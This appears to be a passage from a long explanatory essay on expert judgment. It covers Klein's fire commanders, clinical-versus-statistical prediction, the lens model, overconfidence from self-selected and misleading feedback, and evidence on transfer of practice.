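This seems harder to apply to the chess comparison, because a player's world ranking depends only on adult results. Players who had been in the world's top three had peak ratings 48 points higher than those ranked fourth to tenth, but had been rated 62 points lower at age 14. However, there were only 15 players in one group and nine in the other.

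The review recommends that coaches and teachers encourage young people to practise more than one discipline. This may be good advice, since trying several things helps people find one that suits them and may protect them from injury and burnout. But the researchers in these studies did not assign children to specialise or branch out. Some future champions may have been able to spend time on other sports because they were good enough to catch up later.

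## When can an expert's intuition be trusted?

The number of hours someone has practised is a poor guide to whether to trust a particular judgment of theirs. Asking them to explain it may not help either, because experts often cannot say where their intuitions come from. Psychologists who interviewed experts about their work were impressed by their judgment, but others who compared experts' predictions with simple formulas found that the formulas usually did at least as well.

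### Fire commanders and nurses

In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein wanted to know how fire commanders decide what to do when they have only seconds. According to ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025), the first chief he interviewed said, "I don't make decisions", and insisted that he just followed protocol.

The other commanders saw their work in much the same way. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 officers, who had 23 years' experience on average, about 32 difficult incidents. They identified 156 points at which the officer could have done something else. The officer showed any sign of having compared two or more options at fewer than 12% of these points. At 81%, the officer had recognised a familiar kind of situation and done what normally works in it. Most of the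 decisions took less than a minute.

One officer led his crew into a burning house, found what looked like the source of the fire at the back and turned a hose on it. The water had less effect than he expected. He noticed that the house was getting very hot and very quiet, and he ordered everyone out, although he had no idea what was going on. The floor collapsed within a minute of their leaving. The real fire was in the basement. The officer put his decision down to a "sixth sense", but Klein and colleagues think he noticed that the heat, the quiet and the water's weak effect did not fit the pattern of an ordinary house fire.

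Klein later wrote a paper with Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist best known for his research on errors of judgment, to find out where they disagreed. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes a study of nurses in newborn intensive care. The nurses could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not say how. Researchers took them through particular cases in detail and identified a range of warning signs. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

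These cases show that experts can know more than they can explain, but they don't show how often experts' intuitions are right. Klein and colleagues studied how the officers made decisions and did not assess whether those decisions were correct. They relied on the officers' memories, some more than five years old, and did not formally check whether two people would classify the same decision the same way. Kahneman and Klein give no false-alarm figure for the nurses, which matters because a nurse who worried about every baby would also catch every infection early.

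### Clinicians and formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared the predictions of professionals, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The predictions included how well students would do and which patients would become violent. The formulas used only some of the information the professionals had, yet they were more accurate in almost every case.

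Larger reviews have found a smaller advantage for formulas. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) found that they were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Kahneman and Klein report that, of the 136 studies it reviewed, the formula did better in 63, the clinicians did better in 8, and there was no real difference in the other 65.

The formula does not have to be a good one. Most formulas in this research are linear models, which multiply each piece of information by a weight and add up the results. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, argued that even models with random weights predict better than human judges, as long as each piece of information counts in the right direction. Giving everything the same weight can also work well. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* describes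 how this method helped decide which bullet the Denver police should use.

Kahneman read Meehl's book in 1955, while he was assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt strongly that he was getting to know each candidate and was sure he could tell how well they would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate he met.

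Klein and Meehl could both be right, because they held experts to different standards. Klein's colleagues usually identify experts by asking others in the profession, and compare everyone else with the best of those experts. Researchers in Meehl's tradition compare experts with the best possible use of the information available. A clinician with twenty years' experience could easily make better judgments than a trainee but worse ones than a formula.

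### Intuition as recognition

Kahneman and Klein accept a definition by Herbert Simon, who studied chess players: "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition." A cue in the situation brings stored information to mind, and that information contains the answer. A small child recognises a dog this way without being able to say what makes it a dog.

Much of the evidence comes from chess. Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud while they chose a move. As Larrick and Feiler describe his results, masters quickly thought of a few very good moves, while novices considered more moves and had less idea which were promising. Simon and William Chase estimated that a master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces. Recognising patterns would also explain why masters remember positions from real games much better than random ones.

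Having to go through the evidence item by item can even make experts less accurate. Larrick and Feiler describe an experiment in which doctors diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. Trainee doctors were more accurate if they first read a list of everything visible in the picture, presumably because they would otherwise have missed something. But dermatologists and family doctors were less accurate with the list, which seems to have interfered with their own way of finding the signs that mattered.

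Klein and colleagues' recognition-primed decision model explains how recognition leads to action. One of their cases shows the steps. A woman had jumped from a highway overpass and was hanging, barely conscious, from the metal supports of a sign. Two firefighters had climbed out and were holding her, and their commander had to find a way to secure her.

1. **The commander recognises the kind of situation.** According to Tissington (2004), in *Command decisions*, this tells a commander which cues matter, what to expect, which goals are realistic and what people typically do. Here the typical action was to put her in a rescue harness.
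2. **He imagines carrying out that action.** The harness fastened from the front, but the woman was face down. He pictured the crew turning her over and realised that it would put them all in danger.
3. **He changes the plan or moves on to another.** He thought of a different strap, which had the same problem. Then he remembered the belts that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which fasten easily from behind. He could see no problem with that, so he ordered one.
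4. **He watches whether things go as expected.** If they do not, he reassesses the situation, like the officer in the burning house.

All of this took less than a minute, and the commander never compared two options side by side. But ladder belts are made to fit over a firefighter's thick coat, and the woman slipped through. Luckily, she fell into the arms of another crew on a ladder below. The commander realised afterwards that he could have tied a rope to her wrists. He had not thought of it because firefighters no longer used ropes much for rescues.

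The model works best for someone who has seen many similar situations. One of the fires, at an oil pumping station, burned for almost a week and was unlike anything the local firefighters had dealt with. Officers at that fire relied on recognition at only 10 of 22 decision points, compared with 117 of 134 in the other incidents. The difference may partly be because they had more time and made decisions as a group.

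### Valid cues and a chance to learn them

If intuition is recognition, there has to be something to recognise, and the expert must have had a chance to learn it. Kahneman and Klein conclude that skilled intuition requires both. They call a setting highly valid if the cues people can observe have a stable relationship to what happens next or to the results of possible actions. Learning those cues requires long practice and quick, clear feedback.

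A building that is about to collapse probably gives some warning, and a commander who has been to hundreds of fires has had a chance to learn the signs. But if public information could show that a stock's price was about to rise, investors would buy the stock and the price would already have risen, so someone who has traded stocks for thirty years has had plenty of practice but very little to learn from. When firefighters enter a skyscraper with unexpected damage to the heat shielding around its supports, there may be warning signs that they have never had a chance to learn.

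A setting can be valid and still be very uncertain. Suppose a poker player bets everything on a hand that has an 80% chance of winning. The player will lose one time in five, but someone who regularly finds such bets will come out ahead. Poker players can develop skill because they play thousands of hands. A chief executive who makes three large acquisitions in a career also faces uncertainty, but three results are too few to separate skill from luck. Some settings also give misleading feedback, so people learn the wrong lessons.

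An expert's confidence is not good evidence that either condition holds. Kahneman and Klein ask readers to guess the college GPA of Julie, a graduating student who could read fluently at age four. Most people immediately think of a GPA about as impressive as her early reading. But early reading is only weakly related to college grades, so the best guess is much closer to the average GPA. People have no experience predicting grades from reading age, yet an answer comes to mind as easily as the right move comes to a chess master.

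Confidence often depends on how well the information fits together rather than on how good it is. A job applicant who is charming at the interview and has a charming letter of recommendation can make an employer very sure of a poor decision. Kahneman and Klein therefore advise people to look at how reliably cues in the setting predict outcomes and at what chance the expert had to learn those cues.

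### Professions with and without expertise

James Shanteau had already compared professions in this way in 1992. Kahneman and Klein report which ones he put on each list.

| What Shanteau found | Professions |
|---|---|
| Experienced people perform well | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
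| Experienced people perform poorly | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
| Both, depending on the task | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

The professions where experts perform poorly mostly involve predicting what other people will do. A grain inspector, by contrast, judges a sample that doesn't react to being inspected and that another inspector can check. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, thought this difference explained why psychologists disagreed about experts. Those who studied errors of judgment had mostly looked at professions concerned with behaviour, such as clinical psychology, while those who admired experts had looked at fields such as physics. He thought that, as well as a suitable task, experts need knowledge of their field, certain psychological traits, the cognitive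 skills to make tough decisions and good strategies for making them.

Nurses, physicians and auditors have what Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise, meaning they are skilled at some of their profession's tasks but not others. An auditor may be good at checking whether customers' debts are recorded correctly but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters are better at predicting temperature than hail. Kahneman and Klein think most professions are like this, so a list of trustworthy professions can only be a rough guide.

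Experts can be good at one task and bad at another that looks almost identical. Larrick and Feiler point out that sports experts are good at estimating how many points one American football team will beat another by, but cannot say which teams will do better than the published estimate, because it already reflects most of what anyone knows. Professional teams also have some ability to pick out the best college players, but none is reliably better at it than the others, because they all employ good scouts.

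Experts may not notice when they have moved from a task where their intuition is reliable to one where it isn't. Kahneman worries about financial analysts who understand a company well and therefore feel able to say whether its stock is cheap. Klein is more impressed by experts who know their limits, such as weather forecasters who turn to a colleague with better knowledge of local conditions. They agree that professions with clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes seem to produce more experts who know their limits.

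### The lens model

The lens model, which grew out of the psychologist Egon Brunswik's work, separates the part of an expert's accuracy that depends on the setting from the part that depends on the expert. Suppose an admissions officer predicts the college grades of several hundred applicants from their school grades, test scores and essay ratings. Years later, a researcher obtains the students' actual college grades and fits two linear models to the same three cues, one to predict those grades and the other to predict the officer's forecasts.

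Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give the equation that connects the two models:

*achievement = G × Re × Rs + C × √((1 − Re²) × (1 − Rs²))*

- **Achievement** is the correlation between the officer's predictions and the actual grades.
- **Re** is the predictability of the environment: the correlation between the actual grades and the best linear model of them.
- **Rs** is the officer's consistency: the correlation between the officer's predictions and the linear model of those predictions. It is 1 if the officer always weighs the cues in the same way.
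- **G** is matching: the correlation between the predictions of the two models. It is high if the officer gives the most weight to the cues that matter most.
- **C** is the correlation between the errors of the two models. It is above zero if the officer notices something useful that the models leave out, such as a cue that is not on the list.

Suppose G is 0.9, Re is 0.5, Rs is 0.8 and C is zero. Achievement is then 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36, so the officer's predictions explain only 13% of the variance in grades. The officer weighs the cues almost correctly and is fairly consistent, though someone who saw only that figure might think the officer was bad at the job. Even a perfect judge who relied on a weighted sum of these three cues could achieve only 0.5.

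### Why a model of a judge can beat the judge

If the college replaces the officer with the linear model of the officer's own predictions, G is still 0.9 because the model uses the officer's weights, but the predictions are now perfectly consistent. The model's achievement is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, compared with the officer's 0.36. The model has no extra information about students, but it avoids errors the officer can make, such as marking an applicant down when tired or after reading someone else's brilliant essay.

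In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) tested this idea on psychologists. As Kahneman and Klein describe the study, 29 clinicians used personality test results to decide whether 861 patients were psychotic or neurotic. Each patient also had an independent diagnosis. Goldberg built a model of each clinician from one set of cases, then compared the clinician with the model on new ones. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on.

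The same pattern appears across many tasks. Karelaia and Hogarth combined 78 papers covering 259 tasks (249 in the published version, *Determinants of linear judgment*, 2008) and nearly 320,000 judgments. People's average achievement was 0.55, and models of the same people would have averaged 0.64. Karelaia and Hogarth calculated the second figure from the equation, and they note that a real test would need new cases, as in Goldberg's study.

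A judge can still beat the model by noticing things the model leaves out. In the admissions example, inconsistency lowers the officer's accuracy by 0.09, while the last term of the equation adds about 0.52 × C. The officer therefore does better than the model only if C is above roughly 0.17. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, C averaged 0.03 for novices and 0.17 for experts. Experts do seem to pick up useful information missing from the models, but on average the models still did better than both novices and experts.

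Kahneman and Klein expect formulas to do much better than people in two situations: when the cues are so weak that people struggle to find them and use them consistently, and when a task is so predictable that people mostly fail through lapses of attention. Deciding who should get a personal loan is a task with weak cues, and banks that use formulas for it now make faster, cheaper and fairer decisions. But this does not mean that a formula should replace every expert. A formula needs the right list of cues, a measurable outcome, many similar cases and conditions that do not change much, and a commander looking at a woman hanging from a road sign has none of these.

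### What training can change

Training can improve how well people weigh the cues and how consistently they do it. If the admissions officer learned the ideal weights, achievement would rise from 0.36 to 0.40. Becoming perfectly consistent would raise it to 0.45, and doing both would raise it to 0.50. In this example, consistency helps more than better weights, and a college can get it by calculating the scores in a spreadsheet.

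Further practice with the same three cues will not make students' grades more predictable, but finding a better cue might. If a new kind of interview raised Re from 0.5 to 0.7, achievement would rise to 0.50 even if the officer became no better at weighing the evidence. The study of the nurses was valuable because it identified cues that were not in the textbooks, and researchers then used these warning signs in a programme for new nurses.

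People improve with practice on the tasks in these experiments. In the 163 tasks for which Karelaia and Hogarth could compare scores at the start and end, average achievement rose by 0.18, or 44%, after about 100 practice judgments. People gained more in matching and consistency when researchers told them how the cues were related to the outcome. Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that it helped to tell people the outcome of each case or how they had been weighing the cues.

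That is surprising if quick, clear feedback is essential to skilled intuition. One explanation is that a single outcome is weak evidence when a task is noisy. An excellent applicant may fail because of illness, and an officer who then starts to distrust good test scores will get worse at judging applicants. The experiments were also short. A hundred cases might be a few weeks' work for a professional, while the chess masters in Chase and Simon's research had played seriously for about ten years. Still, the result suggests that when somebody already knows what predicts success, trainers should explain it instead of leaving trainees to work it out from outcomes.

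### Can we know in advance whether a setting is valid?

The theory can be tested only if there is a way to tell whether a setting is valid without looking at how well experts do in it. Otherwise, anyone could attribute every success to good cues and every failure to bad ones. Kahneman and Klein come close to this when they discuss long-range political forecasts. They admit that nobody knew beforehand how the experts in the best-known study would do. When the experts did no better than ordinary newspaper readers, Kahneman and Klein concluded that the task was impossible. They may well be right, but the same result cannot also be evidence for their theory.

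Researchers can use the lens model to estimate how predictable an outcome is without looking at any expert's judgments. *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997) did this for forecasts of temperature and precipitation. The predictability of each task was an excellent guide to forecast accuracy, which varied much more between tasks than between forecasters. The forecasters did about as well as a linear model. This is good evidence for the theory, although it comes from a profession with unusually good feedback.

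The results across many kinds of task are less favourable to the theory. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, the correlation between predictability and achievement was 0.40, so predictability explained only 16% of the variance. Predictability was almost unrelated to how well people weighed the cues (−0.01) or how consistent they were (0.08). A noisy task limited how accurate people could be but did not stop them from learning which cues mattered. The field studies fit the theory better, because people were more consistent when the task was more predictable (0.52).

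Experts were also no more accurate than novices once Karelaia and Hogarth had allowed for differences between their tasks. But most of the experiments gave people a list of cues, and a large part of expertise is knowing what to look for. In tasks with more than three cues, average achievement was 0.62 when people had to work out the cues themselves and 0.46 when the researchers supplied them. These were different tasks, so other things may explain the gap. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* also points out that earlier reviews had not properly corrected for problems such as measurement error, so it is hard to tell from these averages how much predictability matters.

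Experts may also have little advantage where cues are very reliable. *The moderating effects of problem characteristics* proposes that experts are furthest ahead of novices when a problem is moderately structured, because novices can follow a clear procedure and experts have little to go on when a problem has hardly any structure. In a controlled experiment with a moderately structured problem, experts used fewer pieces of information than novices but chose more useful ones, and their judgments were more accurate. They were also more confident, so confidence is not always misleading.

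Showing that a setting is valid is easier than showing that it is not. If a formula predicts the outcome well, there must be valid cues, but a formula that fails may simply be using the wrong ones. A formula based only on the textbook signs of infection would have made the babies' illnesses look less predictable than they were to the nurses. Opinion about what can be predicted can also change as methods improve. *Risk of Violence by Psychiatric Patients* (2008) recalls that thirty years earlier, most people accepted that psychiatrists and psychologists could not predict which patients would become violent. By 2008, a range of methods could do so consistently.

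For many important decisions, nobody can estimate predictability, because there are too few similar cases or the outcome is too hard to measure. Asking whether Kahneman and Klein's two conditions hold is still useful, but the answers will be matters of judgment. An expert who can point to fifty predictions written down before the results were known gives a client much better grounds for trust than one who can only explain why the cues in the field ought to be reliable.

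## Why can experience raise confidence without raising accuracy?

Kahneman had plenty of practice assessing officer candidates and regularly learned how his predictions had turned out, but they hardly became more accurate. *Don't Blink! The Hazards of Confidence* (Kahneman, 2011) describes one of the tests. Eight strangers had to get themselves and a long log over a six-foot wall without the log touching the wall or the ground. Kahneman and a colleague noted who took charge, who was stubborn and who stopped trying after the others rejected his idea. They felt that the stress revealed each man's true nature, and they would happily say of a candidate, "He will be a star."

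Every few months, Kahneman and his colleagues compared the grades they had given candidates with the opinions of commanders at the officer-training school. The poor results depressed them, but their certainty returned within minutes of the next candidates starting the log exercise. Kahneman called this the illusion of validity because it reminded him of visual illusions, which still look real to people who know they are false. Freeman Dyson writes in *How to Dispel Your Illusions* that Kahneman still experienced it after fifty years of warning others about it.

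The comparison may have been slightly unfair to the assessors. They had already ruled out the candidates who seemed weakest, so the school's commanders saw only the rest, and this restriction of range would have weakened the correlation. But Kahneman accepted the figures, so doubts about them do not explain why he stayed so confident.

His explanation is that observers formed a good story about each soldier after watching him at the wall for an hour, and knowing a statistic about last year's candidates did not make this year's story less convincing.

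### Reading more of a case

In 1965 the psychologist Stuart Oskamp tested how learning more about a case affects people's confidence. According to *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, he gave 8 clinical psychologists, 18 psychology graduate students and 6 undergraduates a case study of "Joseph Kidd", a 29-year-old war veteran who had had trouble adjusting as an adolescent. They read it in four parts. After each part they answered the same 25 five-choice questions about Kidd and estimated how likely they were to be right.

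| After reading | Average accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Part 1 | 26% | 33% |
| Part 2 | 23% | 39% |
| Part 3 | 28% | 46% |
| Part 4 | 28% | 53% |

By the end, the judges expected to get about half the questions right but got just over a quarter right. Guessing at random would have given 20%. Of the 32 judges, 30 had become overconfident.

Oskamp used only one patient, and Kidd's history may have been unusually unhelpful for answering those questions. Reading the whole file is usually still a good idea, but feeling surer with every page doesn't necessarily mean that a reader is becoming more accurate.

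### Decisions that select their own feedback

Unlike Kahneman, many people don't hear about their mistakes, because their decisions determine which results they see. Einhorn and Hogarth (1981) summarise a mathematical model of this problem that they published in 1978.

Suppose a panel has enough money for 20 of 100 research projects, and 60 of the 100 would succeed without a grant. The panel cannot tell which ones, so its choices are no better than random, and about 12 of the 20 it funds would have succeeded anyway. A grant also rescues half of the projects that would otherwise fail, which adds 4 more. The panel therefore sees 16 successes out of 20 and concludes that it is good at choosing projects. It never learns that about 64 of the 80 projects it turned down, also 80%, would have succeeded with a grant.

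A panel whose judgment was worse than random would still look good. If only 8 of its 20 choices would have succeeded without grants, the grants would make 6 of the other 12 succeed, and the panel would see 14 successes.

Experience makes the problem worse. After ten years the first panel has seen 160 successes and 40 failures, so it can be quite sure that about 80% of the projects it funds succeed. Almost any panel would feel it had learned something from this record, but the panel still has no evidence that it can tell which projects will succeed.

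In Einhorn and Hogarth's model, people with poor judgment can see mostly good results because success is common, because they accept only a few cases, or because acceptance itself improves the outcome. Overconfidence could develop and persist in the model under a wide range of conditions. The model doesn't establish how many real selection panels are in this position, but grant-makers, employers and university admissions officers all see far more of what happens to the people they accept than to those they reject.

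The obvious way to check a judgment is to accept some cases that look bad. Einhorn and Hogarth describe a waiter who thinks he can tell which customers will tip well and gives them better service. Those customers do tip more, but perhaps because of the service. To find out, he would have to give poor service to some customers he expects to be generous and good service to some he expects to be stingy. If his judgment is good, this test will cost him money, so he may reasonably choose not to run it.

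The panel would also need to wait years for a clear result. Suppose it gives ten grants a year to its favourite projects and ten to projects drawn at random from the rest. If its favourites succeed 90% of the time and the others 80%, it has only about an even chance of finding a statistically significant difference after ten years.

Private investors could check their decisions much more easily, but many seem not to. Kahneman describes a study of 10,000 brokerage accounts over seven years, in which Terry Odean, a finance professor, looked at cases where an investor sold one stock and soon afterwards bought another. Over the following year, the stocks they sold did better than the ones they bought by an average of 3.3 percentage points. An investor who has sold a stock has little reason to keep checking its price, and may remember only that the new one went up.

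### Wicked environments

Feedback can be plentiful but completely misleading. In *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) retell a story about a doctor in a New York hospital in the early twentieth century who was famous for spotting typhoid fever in its earliest stages. He believed the tongue showed early signs of the disease, so he felt patients' tongues. His predictions always came true because he was spreading typhoid with his hands.

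Hogarth calls an environment wicked when its feedback is poor, misleading or missing. In a kind environment, feedback is accurate and plentiful, and people can tell which judgment it applies to.

Hogarth and colleagues work out why an environment is wicked by comparing the cases people learn from with the cases they later have to judge. In their example, a manager uses a test to hire people. If the manager rejects everyone who scores below 10, he or she can't learn how low scorers would do. If new employees get excellent mentors, they may do well whatever their scores. And if the local university lowers its admission standards, the manager may still expect applicants to be as good as before.

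Hiring another hundred people in the same way would not solve any of these problems. This is the main difference between a wicked environment and a merely noisy one, where having more cases helps to even out luck. Still, Hogarth and colleagues point out that with enough random error, people may make worse predictions in a kind environment than in some wicked ones.

Wicked environments can also make people too pessimistic. A manager who tries a new process and gets a bad result in the first week may drop it and never find out that it would have worked. Psychologists call this the hot stove effect, after a cat that burns itself on a hot stove and then avoids cold ones too.

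### Therapists and clinical psychologists

If many professionals work in wicked environments, those with more experience should often be no more accurate than their juniors. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Spengler, White and colleagues, 2009) combined 75 studies of how accurately 4,607 clinicians made judgments about mental health and psychology, such as diagnoses and predictions of how patients would do. Those with more training or clinical experience were more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations, so the average experienced clinician did better than about 55% of the less experienced ones. Later research on another 6,685 clinicians found a similar effect of 0.16 standard deviations.

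Spengler and colleagues describe their result as almost a 13% increase in accuracy, which makes it sound larger than it is. But many of the studies compared people who all had some training, so the results may not reflect what those people learned at the start. One study that compared experienced clinicians with people who had no clinical experience found a difference of 1.71 standard deviations. Clinicians may learn a lot in their first years and very little after that.

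Clinicians' confidence is a weak guide to which of their judgments to trust. In *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making*, Miller, Spengler and Spengler (2015) found a correlation of 0.15 between confidence and accuracy across 36 studies of 1,485 clinicians. They point out that this is better than most researchers had assumed, but confidence still explains only about 2% of the variance in accuracy. A correlation also cannot show whether clinicians are overconfident, because they could overestimate their chance of being right by 30 percentage points every time and still be most confident when they were most likely to be right.

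Following the same people over time is a better way to find out whether they improve. Simon Goldberg and colleagues did this in *Do psychotherapists improve with time and experience?* (2016), using records of 6,591 patients treated by 170 therapists, with nearly five years of data per therapist on average. Patients filled in a standard questionnaire about their symptoms, so the researchers did not have to rely on the therapists' opinions of their own work.

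As the therapists gained experience, their patients improved very slightly less, even after the researchers allowed for differences between patients. Some therapists did get better. Fewer patients also dropped out early as their therapists became more experienced, so the therapists may have learned to keep people in treatment without learning to help them more. They were still competent, with results comparable to those in clinical trials.

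Therapists have some of the same problems as the funding panel. Many people who come to therapy at their worst would feel somewhat better after a few months even without it, and those who leave early rarely come back to explain why.

### Doctors

The evidence on doctors looks even worse at first. Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai's *Systematic Review* (2005) found 62 sets of results comparing doctors' knowledge or quality of care with their age or years in practice. In 32, longer-serving doctors did worse on every measure, and in another 13 they did worse on some measures and no differently on the rest. Only two showed any improvement with experience that did not later reverse.

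The strongest study of patients' health covered 39,007 heart attack patients in hospital and the 4,546 doctors who treated them. After the researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were and how many patients each doctor saw, mortality rose by 0.5% for each year since the doctor graduated. The standard error was 0.27%, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 1%.

However, much of this research measured whether doctors had kept up with medicine. All 12 studies of knowledge found that older doctors knew less. In one of them, doctors under 40 were more likely to believe in heart-attack treatments that trials had shown to work, and less likely to believe in treatments that trials had discredited. Recent graduates would have learned these results at medical school. A doctor who graduated thirty years earlier may have become much better at noticing when a patient is seriously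 ill and still lose marks for an outdated prescription.

Age and years since graduation are also crude measures of experience, because they do not measure how often a doctor has handled the problem in question. They can also obscure improvement early in a career. One of the studies in the review examined how 454 doctors treated 15 kinds of condition, and found that doctors with 6 to 15 years in practice gave the most appropriate care.

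Newer research shows a similar pattern. *Perceptions of Clinical Experience and Scientific Evidence in Medical Decision Making* (2024) cites evidence that patients are more likely to die under hospital doctors in their first year than under those with more than two years' experience. But it also cites evidence that patients of doctors under 40 are less likely to die than patients of older doctors. New doctors probably learn something important on the job, and then either stop learning or fall behind.

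Performance does not level off so early in every job. In *The Measurement and Development of Professional Performance*, Ericsson, Perez and colleagues report that US military personnel improved only modestly on practical tests of their jobs after the first year. Helicopter repair technicians, who can usually find out whether a repair worked, were an exception and kept improving.

The same military research suggests another way people can become confident without becoming skilled. Supervisors' ratings correlated at only about 0.2 with performance on the practical tests. Someone who gets good reviews every year may take them as proof of skill, even though the reviews depend largely on other things.

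### Experts who learn the results

Missing feedback usually can't explain political experts' errors, because newspapers report who won the election. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 people who made their living commenting or advising on politics and economics. He typically asked them to give probabilities for three outcomes, such as an increase, a decrease or little change.

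Macmillan Learning, a textbook publisher, summarises the results of more than 27,000 predictions by experts. The experts were 80% confident on average but right less than 40% of the time, and guessing among the three possible outcomes would have been right about 33% of the time. Years of experience made almost no difference, and the better-known experts were more overconfident. The experts still did clearly better than undergraduates who had read only a short briefing. As with the clinicians, some knowledge helped, but much more of it seemed to add little.

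When the experts were wrong, many said they had been almost right. For example, they said the separatists had almost won the referendum on whether Quebec should leave Canada, which was true, since the separatists lost by about one percentage point. But people who had confidently predicted that loss had been almost wrong, and had no reason to mention it. An expert who counts near misses as successes and narrow successes as clear ones can stay very confident for a whole career.

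Lawyers get a definite result in every case, but that doesn't seem to be enough to make their forecasts accurate. *Insightful or Wishful* (2010) asked 481 American lawyers to name the least they hoped to achieve in a real case and to estimate how likely they were to achieve it.

The researchers compared the lawyers' forecasts with the case results. The lawyers were overconfident on the whole, and those with more years in practice were no better calibrated. Each case has different facts and a different opponent, so a lawyer who loses can nearly always attribute the loss to something that won't apply to the next case.

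Even regular numerical scores may not help if they mostly reflect luck. Kahneman obtained eight years of results for about 25 advisers at a firm that managed rich people's investments. He ranked the advisers in each year and calculated the correlation between the rankings for each of the 28 pairs of years. The correlations averaged 0.01, but would have been well above zero if some advisers had been consistently better than others.

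The firm based bonuses on these results, so every year it was in effect telling some advisers that they were unusually good at their jobs. Kahneman explained his finding to the executives and then to the advisers, and neither group seemed very interested. On the way to the airport, one executive insisted, a little defensively, that nobody could take away what he had achieved at the firm.

### Where experience improves calibration

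Experienced people are not always overconfident. Weather forecasters are the best-known example, and *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* adds expert bridge players and people who set betting odds. All of them make many similar judgments and soon learn how each one turned out.

Forecasters have other advantages over the funding panel and the typhoid doctor. They see what happens whether they predicted sunshine or rain, and their forecasts do not affect the weather. They also put a number on each forecast beforehand, so they cannot easily decide later that they were almost right. Unlike the investment advisers, they have cues that predict the outcome, which is one of Kahneman and Klein's two conditions for skilled intuition.

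Kahneman thinks anaesthetists have a better chance of developing good intuitions than radiologists, even though their education is much the same. An anaesthetist who gives the wrong dose will usually see the effect within minutes, while a radiologist who misses a tumour on a scan may never hear about it.

Learning Spy's *Is teaching a wicked game* quotes a similar comparison by Hogarth, between a meteorologist and an emergency room doctor. The doctor knows a lot and has to decide quickly, but patients soon go home or move to another ward. If a patient sent home with a diagnosis of indigestion has a heart attack two days later, another hospital may deal with it. The first doctor will probably remember the case, if at all, as one more correct diagnosis. A hospital could correct some of these memories by recording how sure its doctors were of each diagnosis and telling them what happened to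 every patient, including those sent home.

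## Does practice in one kind of thinking improve another?

People whose jobs give them poor feedback could practise on something that gives better feedback. A grant-maker who waits ten years to see how a project turns out could take up chess, where a bad move may lose the game the same afternoon. But this would help only if improving at chess also made the grant-maker better at choosing projects.

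At the start of the twentieth century, many teachers believed that schoolwork trained powers such as attention and accuracy, which pupils could then use on anything. Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, tested this by having people practise marking every word that contained both an *e* and an *s*. Before and after the practice, they marked words with other pairs of letters, misspelled words and capital As.

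People improved a lot at the tasks they practised but much less at similar ones. After about 250 minutes of practice at marking English verbs, one person took 30% less time and made half as many errors. When the same person marked other parts of speech, the time hardly changed and errors rose from 15 to 50.

Where practice did carry over, the two tasks had something specific in common. After people practised looking for words containing *e* and *s*, their accuracy improved most on words containing *s* and *p* or *e* and *r*, which shared one of the practised letters. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice in one task improves another only to the extent that the two share identical elements, such as a letter to look for or a way of moving the eyes down a column.

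They admitted their experiments were rough. Many of the results came from one person at a time, and some pages were harder than others. Eight people who took three of the tests twice without practice in between also got 5% to 14% faster, so part of the improvement on similar tasks probably came from having seen the test before. The theory is also hard to apply to complicated skills, because nobody has a list of the elements that make up chess or grant-making.

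### How far is far transfer?

A century later, psychologists were still arguing about whether far transfer happens. In *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, Barnett and Ceci (2002) argued that psychologists had made little progress because they were comparing very different things. Barnett and Ceci proposed nine dimensions for describing how far a transfer is.

Three of these concern what a person has learned. It may be a fixed procedure or a general principle, and it may make the person faster, more accurate or more likely to try a different approach. The person may have to remember to use it, or may only have to carry it out when told to. The other six concern how the setting changes. Didau, who writes about teaching, gives the example of using something from a history lesson in biology, which is a change of knowledge domain. The table compares three transfers on these six dimensions.

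| Dimension | Marking *e*–*s* words, then other words | Speed training on a computer, then driving six years later | A statistics course, then a phone call about baseball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge domain | Same | Finding shapes, then traffic | Statistics, then sport |
| Place | Same | Training centre, then road | Classroom, then home |
| Time | Soon after | Years | Weeks |
| Purpose | Test, then test | Exercise, then daily life | Study, then conversation |
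| Social setting | Same | Small group, then often alone | Class, then one interviewer |
| Form | Same | Screen, then steering wheel | Mostly writing, then speech |

The baseball example is far on all six dimensions, but the student has to carry over a general principle. Barnett and Ceci objected to any single estimate of the size of far transfer because it would average over cases as different as these. They found substantial evidence of transfer under some conditions, but for many of the most important questions, nobody had tested the relevant conditions.

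### Brain training

Much of the research since then has been on cognitive training, in which people practise demanding tasks to improve their general abilities. The most studied kind trains working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. In one common exercise, the *n*-back task, a person sees a series of letters and says whether each matches the letter shown two or three steps earlier. People with better working memory tend to reason better and do better at school, so there was good reason to hope that training it would help with both.

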